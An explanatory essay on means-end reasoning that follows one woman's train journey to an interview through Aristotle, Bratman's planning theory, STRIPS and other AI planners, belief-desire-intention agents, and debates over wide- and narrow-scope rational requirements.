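# Means-end reasoning: how agents choose actions for their ends, and what it takes to choose for good reasons

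## What is means-end reasoning, and what does "for good reasons" add?

Means-end reasoning, also called instrumental reasoning, takes an agent from something it wants and what it believes about the world to an action it expects to bring that thing about. Almost all philosophers accept that it is part of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do rather than about what is the case. Some have argued that it is all of practical reasoning, drawing on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that reason can find the means to what we want but cannot by itself move us to act.

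Nadia has to be at an interview in the next city by 10 a.m. A train leaves at 8:15 and arrives at 9:20. A bus costs half as much and arrives at about 9:40 if the road is clear. A taxi would be the quickest door to door but would cost more than she earns in a day.

An end is whatever an agent is trying to bring about. Nadia's end is to be at the interview by ten. A means here is an action that serves the end, so catching the train is a means, but the train itself is not.

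Nadia also has desires, and some of them conflict. She wants the job, but she also wants to stay in bed. She can have both desires at once because a desire favours an outcome without committing her to pursue it. An intention does commit her. Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, credits Michael Bratman with a convincing case that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. To intend something for the future is to adopt a plan, usually a sketchy one, which then limits what the agent considers. If Nadia decides on Monday night to take the 8:15, she stops comparing it with the bus, turns down a friend's offer of breakfast at half past eight, and starts to think about when to leave the house.

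The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains that intentions also differ from beliefs in that a belief should fit the world, while an intention is meant to make the world fit it. If Nadia notices at seven o'clock that she is not on a train, she has no reason to give up her intention to catch one, but she would have to give up a belief that she was already on one.

Nadia's end is connected to an action by an instrumental belief, which is a belief that some action is a means, or a necessary means, to an end. She believes that catching the train would be enough to get her there, but she does not believe that it is necessary, since she could also take the bus or a taxi. A bus strike and a shortage of taxis would make the train necessary. The difference affects what she can be rationally required to do, because a person who passes over one of several sufficient means need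 not be making a mistake.

The word "reason" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A normative reason, or a good reason in ordinary speech, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. The fact that the 8:15 arrives at 9:20 is a normative reason for Nadia to take it, and the fact that the bus costs half as much is a normative reason to take the bus. One normative reason can outweigh another. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acts. The same consideration can be both, as it is when someone acts for a good reason.

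If Nadia is wrong about the train, her motivating reason may not count in favour of what she does. Suppose that the railway withdrew the 8:15 last month and she has an old timetable. She sets out for the station on the grounds that the train arrives at 9:20, but there is no such train, so its arrival time can't count in favour of setting out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes the same point with Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. It also distinguishes a further kind of reason, the kind that explains an action. The fact that Nadia believes the train runs explains her walk to the station, but when she thinks about what to do, she thinks about trains and not about her own beliefs. Her end, arriving by ten, is not a motivating reason in this sense either. Her motivating reasons are the considerations that bear on how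 to achieve that end.

Catching the train is a means because it causes Nadia to be in the other city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives several other ways in which an action can serve an end:

- The action can be a part of the end. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, and answering the panel's first question is part of doing the interview.
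- It can meet a precondition. Registering for a conference does not carry anyone there, but it opens the door. Nadia's ticket works the same way.
- It can prevent something that would have got in the way. Vaccination can keep off an illness that would have cut short a child's school year. A second alarm clock guards against Nadia's sleeping through the first.
- It can raise the probability of the end and do no more than that. If Nadia leaves the house ten minutes early, the ten minutes will probably make no difference, but they make it less likely that she misses the train.

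When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can always gain a little more safety by giving up a little more of something else, so it has to decide how much to give up. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, deals with this tradeoff.

### Aristotle on finding the means and acting on them

Hitchcock traces the simplest model of this reasoning to ancient Greece. In this model, an agent has a desire for an end and beliefs about how to attain it. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, begins by distinguishing wishing from choosing. We wish for ends, including impossible ones and ones that no effort of ours could bring about, such as a certain athlete's winning. We choose only what we think we can bring about ourselves. For example, Nadia can wish for a job offer, but she can only choose actions such as turning up on time and prepared.

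Deliberation fills the gap between the two by working backwards from the end. The agent takes the end as given and asks how to attain it. If several means would do, the agent looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, the agent asks how to bring that about, and continues until they reach something they can simply do. Nadia, for example, might reason that to be at the interview by ten she must be in the city by a quarter to ten. The 8:15 train would get her there in time, and so would the bus on most days, but with less time to spare, so she prefers the train. To catch it she must reach the station by ten past eight, which means leaving the house at a quarter to eight and getting up from the breakfast table now. Getting up is in her power, so she stops deliberating and gets up.

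Aristotle compares this to the way a geometer analyses a construction, where the last step reached in the analysis is the first to carry out. He says we abandon a line of reasoning when it reaches something impossible, so Nadia would drop the taxi if she could not raise the fare. Help from friends still counts as possible, because the effort to get it starts with her, so she could consider a lift from her brother. He adds that we settle some questions by looking rather than deliberating, such as whether this thing is bread. Someone who deliberated about those questions too would never finish.

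"We deliberate not about ends but about means," Aristotle writes, giving the example of a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal. This is hard to dispute as a claim about a single piece of deliberation, which needs an end to start from. But Nadia can still deliberate about whether to go to the interview, because going is itself a means to her end of getting the job. Aristotle's example does not settle the harder question of whether we can deliberate about every end in this way.

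So far Nadia has found an action. Aristotle discusses the step from finding an action to performing it in a well-known passage in Chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, a short treatise on how animals move. His agent thinks that he needs a covering and that a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He also thinks that he ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. The conclusion of an ordinary inference is a further thought, but here it is an action, and it follows at once unless something prevents it. Aristotle sorts the premises into those "of the good and of the possible". The first kind presents something as wanted, and the second presents it as within reach. An animal wants to drink, sees water, and drinks. Nadia wants to be on the 8:15, sees it at the platform with its doors open, and gets on.

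Philosophers later called this pattern the practical syllogism, a phrase Aristotle does not use, and have usually read it as a picture of deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) argues instead that Aristotle wants to explain what triggers a movement, in insects as much as in people, and not to set out an agent's reasons for acting. It acknowledges that other scholars disagree. The thirsty animal seems to me to favour the triggering reading, since the animal does not search for anything.

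The coat example is less clear-cut, because Aristotle adds that a coat requires B first, and B requires A, so the agent starts by getting A. This is a short version of the backward search in the *Ethics*. The encyclopedia's account can accommodate it by treating deliberation as a more demanding way of arriving at the premise about what is possible. On that view, the agent finds the action by searching backward, and the syllogism then triggers it.

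Philosophers disagree about what practical reasoning ends in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason, some think it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, others in an intention, and others, often appealing to Aristotle, think it can end in the action itself. Nadia's planning on Monday night is a problem for the view that it always ends in action, since she seems to have finished her reasoning hours before there is a train to board. All sides accept that practical reason includes some capacity to change one's intentions.

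### Three things that "for good reasons" can mean

Someone who says that Nadia chose for good reasons might mean that her attitudes fit together, that her end and means are in fact worth choosing, or that she chose them because of what makes them worth choosing. People confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Structural rationality is about whether a person's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on a bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. Nadia would be in the same position if she intended to be at the interview, believed that this required her to intend to catch the 8:15, and did not intend to catch it. Philosophers call avoiding this clash means-end coherence. We can tell that she is incoherent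 without knowing anything about the timetable or the job, but we would need to know about both to judge whether the trip is worth making. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that coherence cannot be the same as responding to reasons, whatever kind of reasons those are. Not everyone agrees, but changes to Nadia's story make the separation look right.

Suppose first that the firm interviewing Nadia sells pensioners savings plans that it knows to be worthless. She knows it too, and she wants the commission. She works out the best route, forms the intention and catches the train. Her attitudes are fully coherent, but her end is not worth pursuing. Aristotle says that a bad man who is clever can calculate correctly and still lack excellence in deliberation, because what he gets is "a great evil". A philosopher who thinks that all reasons come from the agent's own desires may refuse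 to condemn Nadia's end. But even on that view, an agent with coherent attitudes can lack a good reason to take the means she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes the tonic with petrol, which she takes for gin. Her intentions are coherent, but she has no reason to drink what is in the glass. Nadia makes the same kind of mistake when she relies on her old timetable.

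Now suppose the job is a decent one and the train is the best way to get there, but Nadia picks the train because an astrologer told her that rail travel is lucky for her this week. She believes that a lucky journey will get her there by ten, and she has never looked at the arrival time. Her attitudes fit together, since a belief in astrology can be badly supported without conflicting with anything else she thinks. Her end and her means are both worth choosing, but she doesn't choose the train for the reasons that make it a good choice. Aristotle also notes that a person can reach the right action through a false syllogism, one with a false middle term. In Nadia's case, the false middle term is "lucky". She would have boarded the train even if it had been due in at noon, so she lacks reason-responsiveness, the disposition to choose differently when the relevant reasons are different. How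 far that disposition explains what it is to act for a reason is a separate question.

Someone whose beliefs are true can also fail to act for the reasons that support an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action gives the example of a Chancellor who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she brings it in because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She has the facts right and does what the reasons favour, but she doesn't do it for those reasons.

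In the last version, Nadia's father has persuaded her that she ought to stay at home because people like them do not get jobs like that. He is wrong, but she believes him. In the morning she goes anyway, because the work is interesting, the pay is good and the 8:15 will get her there. These are the things that make the trip worth making. She can grant that they count for something while mistakenly judging that other things count for more. So she chooses a worthwhile end and a sound means because of what is good about them, but her attitudes clash, since she intends to do what she believes she ought not to do. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, and usually treat it as a form of irrationality, though here it leads her to the better choice.

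In each of these versions except the one with the old timetable, a bystander would see a woman board the 8:15 and arrive on time. The claim about Nadia's motives entails the claim about worth, because nobody can choose something for what makes it worth choosing unless it is worth choosing. The claim about coherence entails neither of the others, and the akratic Nadia shows that they don't entail it.

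"In fact worth choosing" needs one refinement. Suppose that Nadia does everything well and a tree falls across the line at half past eight. The train was the wrong choice relative to all the facts, but the right one relative to anything she could have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality discusses a similar case, in which Lois eats a piece of fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. There was a decisive reason for her not to eat it, but it would be odd to call her irrational. Many philosophers therefore say that a rational agent need respond only to the reasons that her evidence makes available. Fogal and Worsnip regard this as the most promising version of the idea, though they doubt that anyone has made it precise. Both standards are useful. A friend who knew that the tree was about to fall would be right to tell Nadia to take the bus,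 but nobody could fairly blame Nadia for taking the train.

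## How does a system get from an end to an action?

Aristotle's agent reasons back from an end to something they can do at once, but Aristotle says little about how the agent finds each step. Anyone programming a computer to reason this way has to specify how. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw did so in the late 1950s with a program called the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon also collected records of people working through problems, and Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, credits those records with helping to inspire the first accounts of means-end reasoning in artificial intelligence.

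The program's method, means-ends analysis, starts by finding a difference between the present state and the end. The program then looks up an operator that reduces differences of that kind. An operator describes what has to be true before an action is possible and what the action changes. If the operator's preconditions hold, the program applies it and compares the new state with the end. If they don't, meeting them becomes a subgoal, and the program runs the same procedure on that.

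At seven o'clock the difference between where Nadia is and where she has to be is a long distance, and trains reduce long distances. She can't board a train from her kitchen, so getting to the station becomes a subgoal. The distance to the station is shorter, and she can walk it right away. In the program, the table that links differences to operators plays the role of Nadia's instrumental beliefs. People supplied that table, so the program did not have to discover that trains reduce long distances.

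### Nadia's journey as a STRIPS plan

STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) was a program for planning a robot's movements among boxes and doorways. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) kept the General Problem Solver's strategy but described the world in much more detail, as a set of logical statements they called a world model. Each operator has preconditions, a list of statements to delete from the model, and a list of statements to add.

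Suppose that Nadia starts at home with the train fare in her pocket, and that the station is the only place to buy a ticket. Three operators are enough to get her to the city:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the station | At home | At home | At the station |
| Buy a ticket | At the station; has the fare | Has the fare | Has a ticket |
| Ride the train | At the station; has a ticket | At the station; has a ticket | In the city |

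Russell (2010), in *Classical Planning*, writes the effect of an action *a* on a state *s* as follows:

Result(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

An action performed in *s* removes the statements on its delete list from those true in *s*, then adds the statements on its add list. Walking therefore turns "at home, has the fare" into "at the station, has the fare".

To plan backwards, a program looks for an action that adds something it needs and deletes nothing else it needs. It crosses off whatever the action adds and writes in the action's preconditions instead. For Nadia this takes three steps:

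1. The end is to be in the city. Only riding the train adds that, so Nadia now needs to be at the station and to have a ticket.
2. Buying a ticket adds the ticket and leaves her at the station. She now needs to be at the station and to have the fare.
3. Walking adds being at the station and leaves her with the fare. She now needs to be at home and to have the fare, and both are already true.

Read in reverse, the steps give the plan, which is to walk to the station, buy a ticket and ride the train.

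At the second step the program could have chosen walking instead of buying. The walk would then come immediately before the ride, so Nadia would already need a ticket when she left home. But she can only get one at the station, so she would have to be in two places at once. Nilsson and Fikes's worked example includes a general statement that an object in one place is not in another. A program with such a statement can detect the contradiction, drop this order and try the other one, much as Aristotle's agent drops a line of thought that reaches something impossible.

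The second step also relied on the assumption that buying a ticket does not move Nadia away from the station. An earlier planning system by Cordell Green needed an explicit statement for every such non-effect. If a robot moved, Green's system had to prove that the boxes were still where they had been. The difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged is known as the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes deal with it by adopting the convention that anything not listed in an operator's description stays as it was. This saves a great deal of work, but a plan is then only as good as the descriptions of the actions. The table above doesn't include the time, for example, so the system would produce the same plan at noon, when the interview is over.

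STRIPS works backwards from the end to pick an operator, but as soon as that operator's preconditions hold in the current model, it applies the operator and continues from the new model. In the worked example, a robot stands at place *a*, with box B at *b* and box C at *c*. The task is to get B to *k* and C away from *c*. The robot goes to *c*, pushes C to *b*, and then pushes B to *k*. C ends up at *b* because the plan left C's destination open until a later step needed the robot at *b*. The program was unfinished when Nilsson and Fikes described it, so the example illustrates the design and does not record an actual run.

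Applying an operator changes a model, but the robot moves only when it runs the routine that corresponds to that operator. Similarly, Nadia can work out the whole journey on Monday night without leaving her chair.

### Searching forwards

A planner can also start from the present. It applies every action whose preconditions hold, then does the same to each state that results, until it reaches a state in which the end is true. This is easy with Nadia's three actions, because only one is possible at each point. On a real morning she could also make tea, ring her brother or repaint the hall, and each of those would lead to a state with more options.

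Russell's example is buying one particular book online. Ten-digit book numbers allow ten billion different purchases, and an unguided forward search would have to start going through them. A backward search starts from the goal of owning that book, so it considers only the purchase that achieves it. In another example, there are ten airports, each with five planes and twenty pieces of cargo, and the task is to move all the cargo from one airport to another. The obvious solution takes 41 steps: load the twenty pieces into one plane, fly it across and unload them. But an average state has about 2,000 possible actions, so a search to that depth would cover about 2,000 to the power of 41 possibilities.

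For these reasons, researchers assumed from about 1961 until about 1998 that forward search was impractical. Better heuristics made it practical. A heuristic is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the end, and a program can derive one from the action descriptions, for example by solving an easier problem in which no action makes a true fact false. So a program can use the end to decide which actions are worth considering when it searches backwards, and which of the resulting states are worth pursuing when it searches forwards.

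Finding the best plan can be much harder than finding one that works. Russell reports that for cargo problems like this one, an algorithm can always find a plan, or show that none exists, in a time that grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. Deciding whether a plan of at most a given length exists is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems. An agent with limited time may therefore do better to settle for a plan that works.

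### What kind of inference is this?

In 1966 the British philosopher Anthony Kenny raised a difficulty about the logic of such reasoning, using an example based on Aristotle. In Thomason's version, a doctor reasons that a man is to be healed. The man will be healed if his humours are balanced, they will be balanced if he is heated, and he will be heated if he is rubbed. So the doctor will rub him.

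This is not a valid deduction, though it looks sensible. "If he is rubbed, he will be heated" allows someone who knows that the man has been rubbed to conclude that he will be heated. The doctor reasons in the opposite direction, from the heating to the rubbing, like someone who infers from a wet street that it has rained. Nadia could use the same pattern to conclude both that she will take the train and that she will take the bus, since either would get her there.

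The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright avoided the problem by strengthening the premises. In his version, the doctor wants to heal the man and believes that the man won't be healed unless his humours are balanced, that they won't be balanced unless he is heated, and that he won't be heated unless he is rubbed. Therefore the doctor must rub him. Each step now goes from an end to something necessary for it. Nadia could argue in the same way that she must catch the 8:15 on the day of the bus strike, when there are no taxis.

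Thomason objects that premises like these are usually implausible. There is more than one way to warm a patient, and choosing between ways is a characteristic part of means-end reasoning. Necessary means may also not be enough. Nadia will not get the job unless she turns up, so she must turn up, but that alone will not get her the job. If she reasoned only from necessary means, she could act on every conclusion and still fail.

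Kenny still allowed inferences to sufficient means but changed the standard of validity. The rules of deduction ensure that we never pass from something true to something false. Kenny proposed that the rules of practical inference should ensure that we never pass from a plan that is satisfactory for our purposes to one that is not. A plan is satisfactory for a purpose if carrying it out would achieve the purpose. We may therefore infer a plan from a purpose whenever ordinary logic and the facts let us deduce that the purpose will be achieved if the plan is carried out. This logic of satisfactoriness reverses the direction of deduction, which goes from the plan to the purpose. It makes the doctor's reasoning valid, and it lets Nadia infer the train, the bus and the taxi without contradiction, since one satisfactory plan does not exclude another.

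It also allows plans that do more than the purpose requires. If Nadia catches the 8:15 and sets fire to the station café, she will still be at the interview by ten. Kenny can reply that a plan is satisfactory only relative to a set of wishes, and that the arson plan fails once we add her wish not to hurt anyone. But this makes the reasoning defeasible, meaning that an added premise can undermine a conclusion that was previously justified. That never happens in a valid deduction. New information can have the same effect as a new wish. "If I take the 8:15, I'll be there by 9:20" normally means "if nothing goes wrong", so it no longer supports catching the train once Nadia learns there is a tree on the line.

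Thomason does not think Kenny's theory gives an account of validity that matches the reasoning. The arson case suggests one reason why. A plan that satisfies the wishes Nadia has listed so far may be terrible, and she could never finish the list.

According to Thomason, the debate of the 1960s stalled because its participants assumed that a successful formalisation had to be deductive, and computer scientists later got past the impasse with formal theories of planning. In the STRIPS example, it follows deductively from the table of actions that walking, buying and riding will take Nadia from home to the city, but not that she should or will do these things, since she might find another plan that also works and prefer it.

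### Comparing one means with another

Nadia needs some way to rank plans that would all work. In *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) start with someone who wants to open a parcel and has to choose between a knife, scissors and bare hands. They build on von Wright's account of what makes an instrument good, and they use the agent's own experience to explain where beliefs about means come from and how the agent can compare means.

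In their logic, a type of action is an instrument for an agent's purpose if it has achieved that purpose for the agent at least once and the agent expects it to do so again in the immediate future. It is an excellent instrument if it has also never failed. One instrument is better than another if it has a better record, which they measure with a success ratio:

success ratio = achievements ÷ (achievements + failures)

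An achievement counts only if the action would have secured the result, so a lucky coincidence does not improve the record. A failure counts only if the agent expected success. If Nadia once took the late bus knowing it would not arrive in time, that trip does not count against the bus.

The ratio can mislead when the record is short. If Nadia has taken the train to the city twenty times and arrived on time eighteen times, and has taken the bus twice and arrived on time both times, the train scores 0.9 and the bus scores 1. This makes the bus an excellent instrument and the better of the two. So van Berkel and colleagues also call an instrument good relative to a chosen threshold if it meets that threshold, which can be a minimum ratio, a minimum number of successes, or both. If Nadia requires at least five successes, the bus doesn't qualify. She can also limit how far back she looks, since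 trips she took before the railway was modernised may be a poor guide to whether the train will be on time now.

These judgements are also defeasible. An action may fail even when it has worked every time so far and the agent reasonably expects it to work again. The logic can represent such a case because it distinguishes the futures an agent expects from the one that happens.

The account has gaps that matter for a journey like Nadia's. It leaves out sequences of actions, so it can compare riding the train with riding the bus but cannot assess the plan to walk, buy a ticket and ride. An action that Nadia has never tried cannot count as an instrument for her, even if a timetable or a friend gives her good reason to expect it to work. The ranking also measures only how reliably an action serves one purpose, so if the taxi has never been late, it ranks as an excellent instrument whatever it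 costs.

### Choosing with limited time

All these comparisons take time, and the train leaves at 8:15. Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how an agent can avoid most of them by settling questions in advance. According to Hitchcock, practical reasoning produces intentions, which then become inputs to further reasoning. Intentions also let people coordinate their actions over time and with one another. For example, Nadia's brother can arrange to feed her cat on Tuesday because she has decided when to leave.

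The plan Nadia adopts on Monday night is only partial. It leaves open which shoes to wear and which way to walk to the station, so she has to fill in the means and the preparatory steps before it is too late to take them. The plan also filters out options she believes are incompatible with it, as it did her friend's breakfast. In a related idea for STRIPS, Nilsson and Fikes suggested that a plan could contain fictitious operators, steps that no routine yet carries out, on the assumption that the program would solve those subproblems when it came to them.

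A filter that an agent could never override would be dangerous. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack described a design for artificial agents that combines the filter with an override, which lets through incompatible options that look promising enough to justify thinking again. Suppose that a neighbour who is driving to the city offers to drop Nadia at the door of the firm. The filter would discard the lift because it is incompatible with taking the train, but the override could let it through. The override has to be selective enough that Nadia doesn't spend the morning reconsidering, but not so selective that she misses the lift.

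An agent may also have to reconsider because of something it learns along the way. Thomason describes a man who dislikes lifts and sets out to visit his stockbroker for the first time. He takes the bus, finds the building and discovers that the office is on the 22nd floor. He had left this part of his plan unspecified and dislikes what it turns out to involve, although nothing in the plan had gone wrong.

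Software designers turned Bratman's ideas into belief-desire-intention architectures, which run in a loop. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe its stages. Imagine a travel assistant for Nadia that works this way:

1. Belief revision: a message arrives that the 8:15 is cancelled, and the assistant updates its record of which trains are running.
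2. Option generation: from its beliefs and its existing intentions, it produces a set of desires, which need not be consistent with one another. It might list both the bus and the taxi.
3. Filtering: it keeps only options that are achievable and consistent. The taxi exceeds Nadia's spending limit, so the bus becomes the intention.
4. Execution: it selects a plan for getting her onto the bus, books a seat, and returns to the first stage with whatever news comes in.

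In most systems of this kind, programmers write the plans beforehand and the agent picks one. This makes the agent fast, but the programmers have done much of the means-end reasoning. If the road is closed and nobody has written a plan for that, the agent cannot work one out. A planner like STRIPS can put together a sequence of actions that no one has thought of, if it has the right operators.

Researchers now add machine learning at every stage of the loop. The survey by Agiollo and Omicini also covers agents built on language models whose designers do not mention beliefs, because it counts the text in which such an agent stores its description of the world as corresponding to a set of beliefs. This is a reasonable way to classify designs, but it does not show that any of these systems has intentions in Bratman's sense, which would have to filter the system's options and resist reconsideration.

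### Why have goals at all?

The philosopher John Pollock, who also built a software agent called OSCAR, discusses Markov decision planning in *Evaluative Cognition*. Instead of using goals, this approach assigns a value to every possible state of the world and then computes an optimal policy, which is a rule that gives the best action in each state. Pollock objects that no real agent could do this. Even if only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world affected what the agent should do, the policy would have to cover 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰. By his figures, that is a trillion times the number of elementary particles in the universe.

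Pollock's argument counts against a policy that lists every state separately. It is weaker against a short rule such as "take the earliest train that is running", which covers an enormous number of states without listing them. But someone still has to find a rule that works well, and the argument shows that an agent cannot find one by going through the states one at a time.

Pollock instead gives the agent goals. A goal is a state of the world that the agent values and believes will not, or may not, come about unless it acts. Goals make the search for plans manageable. Most plans an agent could put together at random would be worthless, but a plan that would achieve a goal probably has some merit.

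The presumption in favour of such a plan can be defeated, because plans have side effects and because the value of a goal can depend on how the agent reaches it. Pollock imagines someone who wants vanilla ice cream and can get it from a friend by eating a dill pickle first. The plan achieves the goal, but the ice cream is not as good after the pickle. An agent therefore uses values both to choose goals and to decide which plans to adopt. When deciding whether to adopt a plan, it has to consider everything the plan is likely to bring about and judge the plan together with its other plans. If Nadia also means to collect her car from a garage in the city on Tuesday, a return ticket is a waste of money.

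To weigh likely outcomes, an agent needs numerical values that it can multiply by probabilities. Pollock argues that the agent could not store a ranking of all the situations it might have to compare, for the same reason that it could not store an optimal policy. It can instead store values for simple features, add them up, and separately store exceptions such as ice cream after pickles. He estimates that with 150 relevant features, this takes about 300 entries, whereas a ranking would take 2 to the power of 300.

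An agent can't calculate what to do at every moment. In Hitchcock's account of the full model, "quick and inflexible" modules generate goals such as relieving hunger, which the agent adopts unless reasoning overrules them. Adopting a plan then produces further desires to carry out its steps, and the agent acts on its desires to do something now. When those conflict, it acts on the strongest, but Hitchcock doubts that it always should. Someone rationing water in an emergency may have a strong desire to drink and only a weak desire to wait. Pollock seems to assume that in a fully rational agent, reasoning would remove the desire to drink. Hitchcock thinks it would also be rational to keep wanting the water but not drink it.

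## What does instrumental rationality forbid?

The obvious norm for means-end reasoning, "take the means to your ends", is wrong if an end is anything a person wants. In an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Way describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film that is playing for the last time. Whatever this person does, they will fail to take the means to something they want, and that isn't irrational. It would be irrational, however, to intend to finish the paper and then do nothing about it. Much recent work on the norm therefore starts from what people intend.

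### From a rough norm to an exact one

"Take the means to what you intend" is still too demanding, because most ends can be achieved in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get them there, but intends to go by sea instead because they think it is cheaper. There is nothing wrong with this. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, makes the same point with a donor who posts a cheque to a charity and ignores its cash box. The norm has to be about means that the agent believes are necessary.

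The conflict depends on what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose Nadia thinks that the bus strike is still on and that she can't get a taxi, but the strike ended last night. The train isn't necessary, but if she intends to be at the interview and doesn't intend to catch the train, her attitudes still conflict.

Next, suppose that your dentist intends to remove your tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing you pain, but she doesn't intend to cause you pain. Her attitudes are coherent, because the pain will come whether or not she intends it, so she can expect to remove the tooth without that intention. But she also believes that she will remove the tooth only if she intends to use her instruments, and it would be irrational of her not to intend to use them. So an agent who intends an end is irrational in not intending the means only if she believes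 that *intending* the means is necessary, and not just that the means will have to occur.

The norm should also apply only when an agent believes that she has to intend the means now. Suppose a new doctoral student intends to earn her degree and believes that, once the dissertation is finished, she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She has no such intention today, but she may reasonably trust herself to form it when the time comes. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and practical reason, concludes that opportunities for means-end incoherence may be very rare. Brunero also allows a short grace period for someone who has just realised that a means is necessary, since it takes time to adjust one's attitudes, though nobody can say exactly how long that period lasts.

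With these refinements, a person is means-end incoherent at a time *t* if they intend at *t* to do E, believe at *t* that they will do E only if they intend at *t* to do M, and do not intend at *t* to do M. If I stands for intending and B for believing, both at *t*, the forbidden combination is:

I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M)) ∧ ¬I(M)

Some philosophers replace "does not intend" with "refuses to intend", which weakens the norm. Nadia meets the "does not intend" condition at 7:45 on the day of the strike if she intends to be at the interview, believes she will get there only if she intends now to catch the 8:15, and does not intend to catch it.

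According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers largely agree that anyone in this state violates some requirement. But people can believe something without being certain of it. Suppose I believe that I will arrive on time only if I steal my neighbour's car, which I won't do, but I think there is a very small chance I could make it by bicycle. It may be rational for me to go on intending to arrive on time. The encyclopedia suggests that what is rational here is to have arriving on time as a goal, which demands less than an intention. This saves the formula only if we can distinguish intending to arrive on time from merely aiming to.

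### The ruler and his rival

Philosophers disagree about what the requirement asks of someone who has the end and the belief. If R stands for "rationality requires", the two main readings are:

| Reading | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | [I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M))] → R[I(M)] | If you have the end and the belief, rationality requires you to intend the means. |
| Wide scope | R[(I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M))) → I(M)] | Rationality requires that, if you have the end and the belief, you intend the means. |

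The formulas differ only in whether R governs the intention to take the means (narrow scope) or the whole conditional (wide scope). The wide-scope requirement therefore forbids having the end and the belief without the intention. Both readings imply that Nadia is irrational at a quarter to eight.

The two readings have different implications for a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, it follows that rationality requires him to intend the killing. If we ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend it. He would have given himself an obligation to intend murder just by intending to stay in power. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most of them find it unacceptable.

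The wide-scope reading doesn't imply that rationality requires the ruler to intend to kill his rival. He can comply by intending the killing, by giving up his intention to stay in power, or by giving up his belief that the killing is necessary. To derive a requirement to intend the killing, we would need a further rule: if rationality requires that *p* only if *q*, and *p* is true, then rationality requires *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers reject that rule. John Broome is the best-known defender of the wide-scope reading.

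The ruler example is a problem for the narrow-scope reading even if we leave open whether anyone ought to be rational. Way argues in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* that when an intention is obviously crazy, or a belief comes from wishful thinking, it is implausible that rationality requires a person to form a further intention based on it. That further intention would be irrational too.

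Defenders of the narrow-scope reading can reply that "ought" has several senses. Mark Schroeder thinks that anyone who intends an end ought, in a subjective sense, to take the means. In this sense, you ought to take a sip if you reasonably but wrongly believe that your glass contains gin. Stephen Finlay proposes an instrumental sense, in which "you ought to take the means" says roughly that you won't achieve the end otherwise. In Finlay's sense, it is harmless to say that the ruler ought to kill his rival. But a statement about what it takes to stay in power is not a criticism of the ruler, so it is hard to see why he would be irrational if he didn't intend to kill his rival. Way leaves it to both philosophers to show that their sense of "ought" exists and explains what is wrong with failing to intend the means.

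### When the ruler cannot change his mind

Suppose that the ruler is psychologically unable to give up either his ambition or his belief. He can then satisfy the wide-scope requirement only by intending to kill his rival. If he ought to satisfy it, and if anyone who ought to do something ought also to take the necessary means, he ought to intend the killing after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* credits this objection to Kieran Setiya, who drew on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan. Raz reaches a similar result for a ruler who can change his mind. He holds that a reason to bring about one of several things is a reason to bring about each of them, so a reason to be coherent would give the ruler some reason to intend the killing.

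One reply is to deny that obligations and reasons pass to means in these ways. Bratman replies instead that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that part of his life. He then has no reason to be coherent there, and so no such reason can pass to the means. Bratman admits the drawback that the ruler would still be irrational but would have no reason to stop being so. Brunero adds that a man may not know that his ambition is fixed. He might reflect carefully, decide to keep it and choose the means, which looks like self-government.

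Setiya's objection works only if the ruler ought to be coherent. Someone who uses the wide-scope formula only to identify irrational combinations of attitudes can accept everything in the example. The ruler has two attitudes that he can't change and that make him incoherent unless he plans a murder, and it may be better for him to be incoherent.

### Three ways out that do not seem equal

Another objection doesn't depend on obligation. On the day of the strike, Nadia could become coherent by intending to catch the train, by giving up on the interview, or by ceasing to believe that she needs the train. The wide-scope requirement treats these alike. But if she stays in bed and tells herself that, since she clearly isn't going to catch the train, there must be some other way to get there, she seems to be making things worse.

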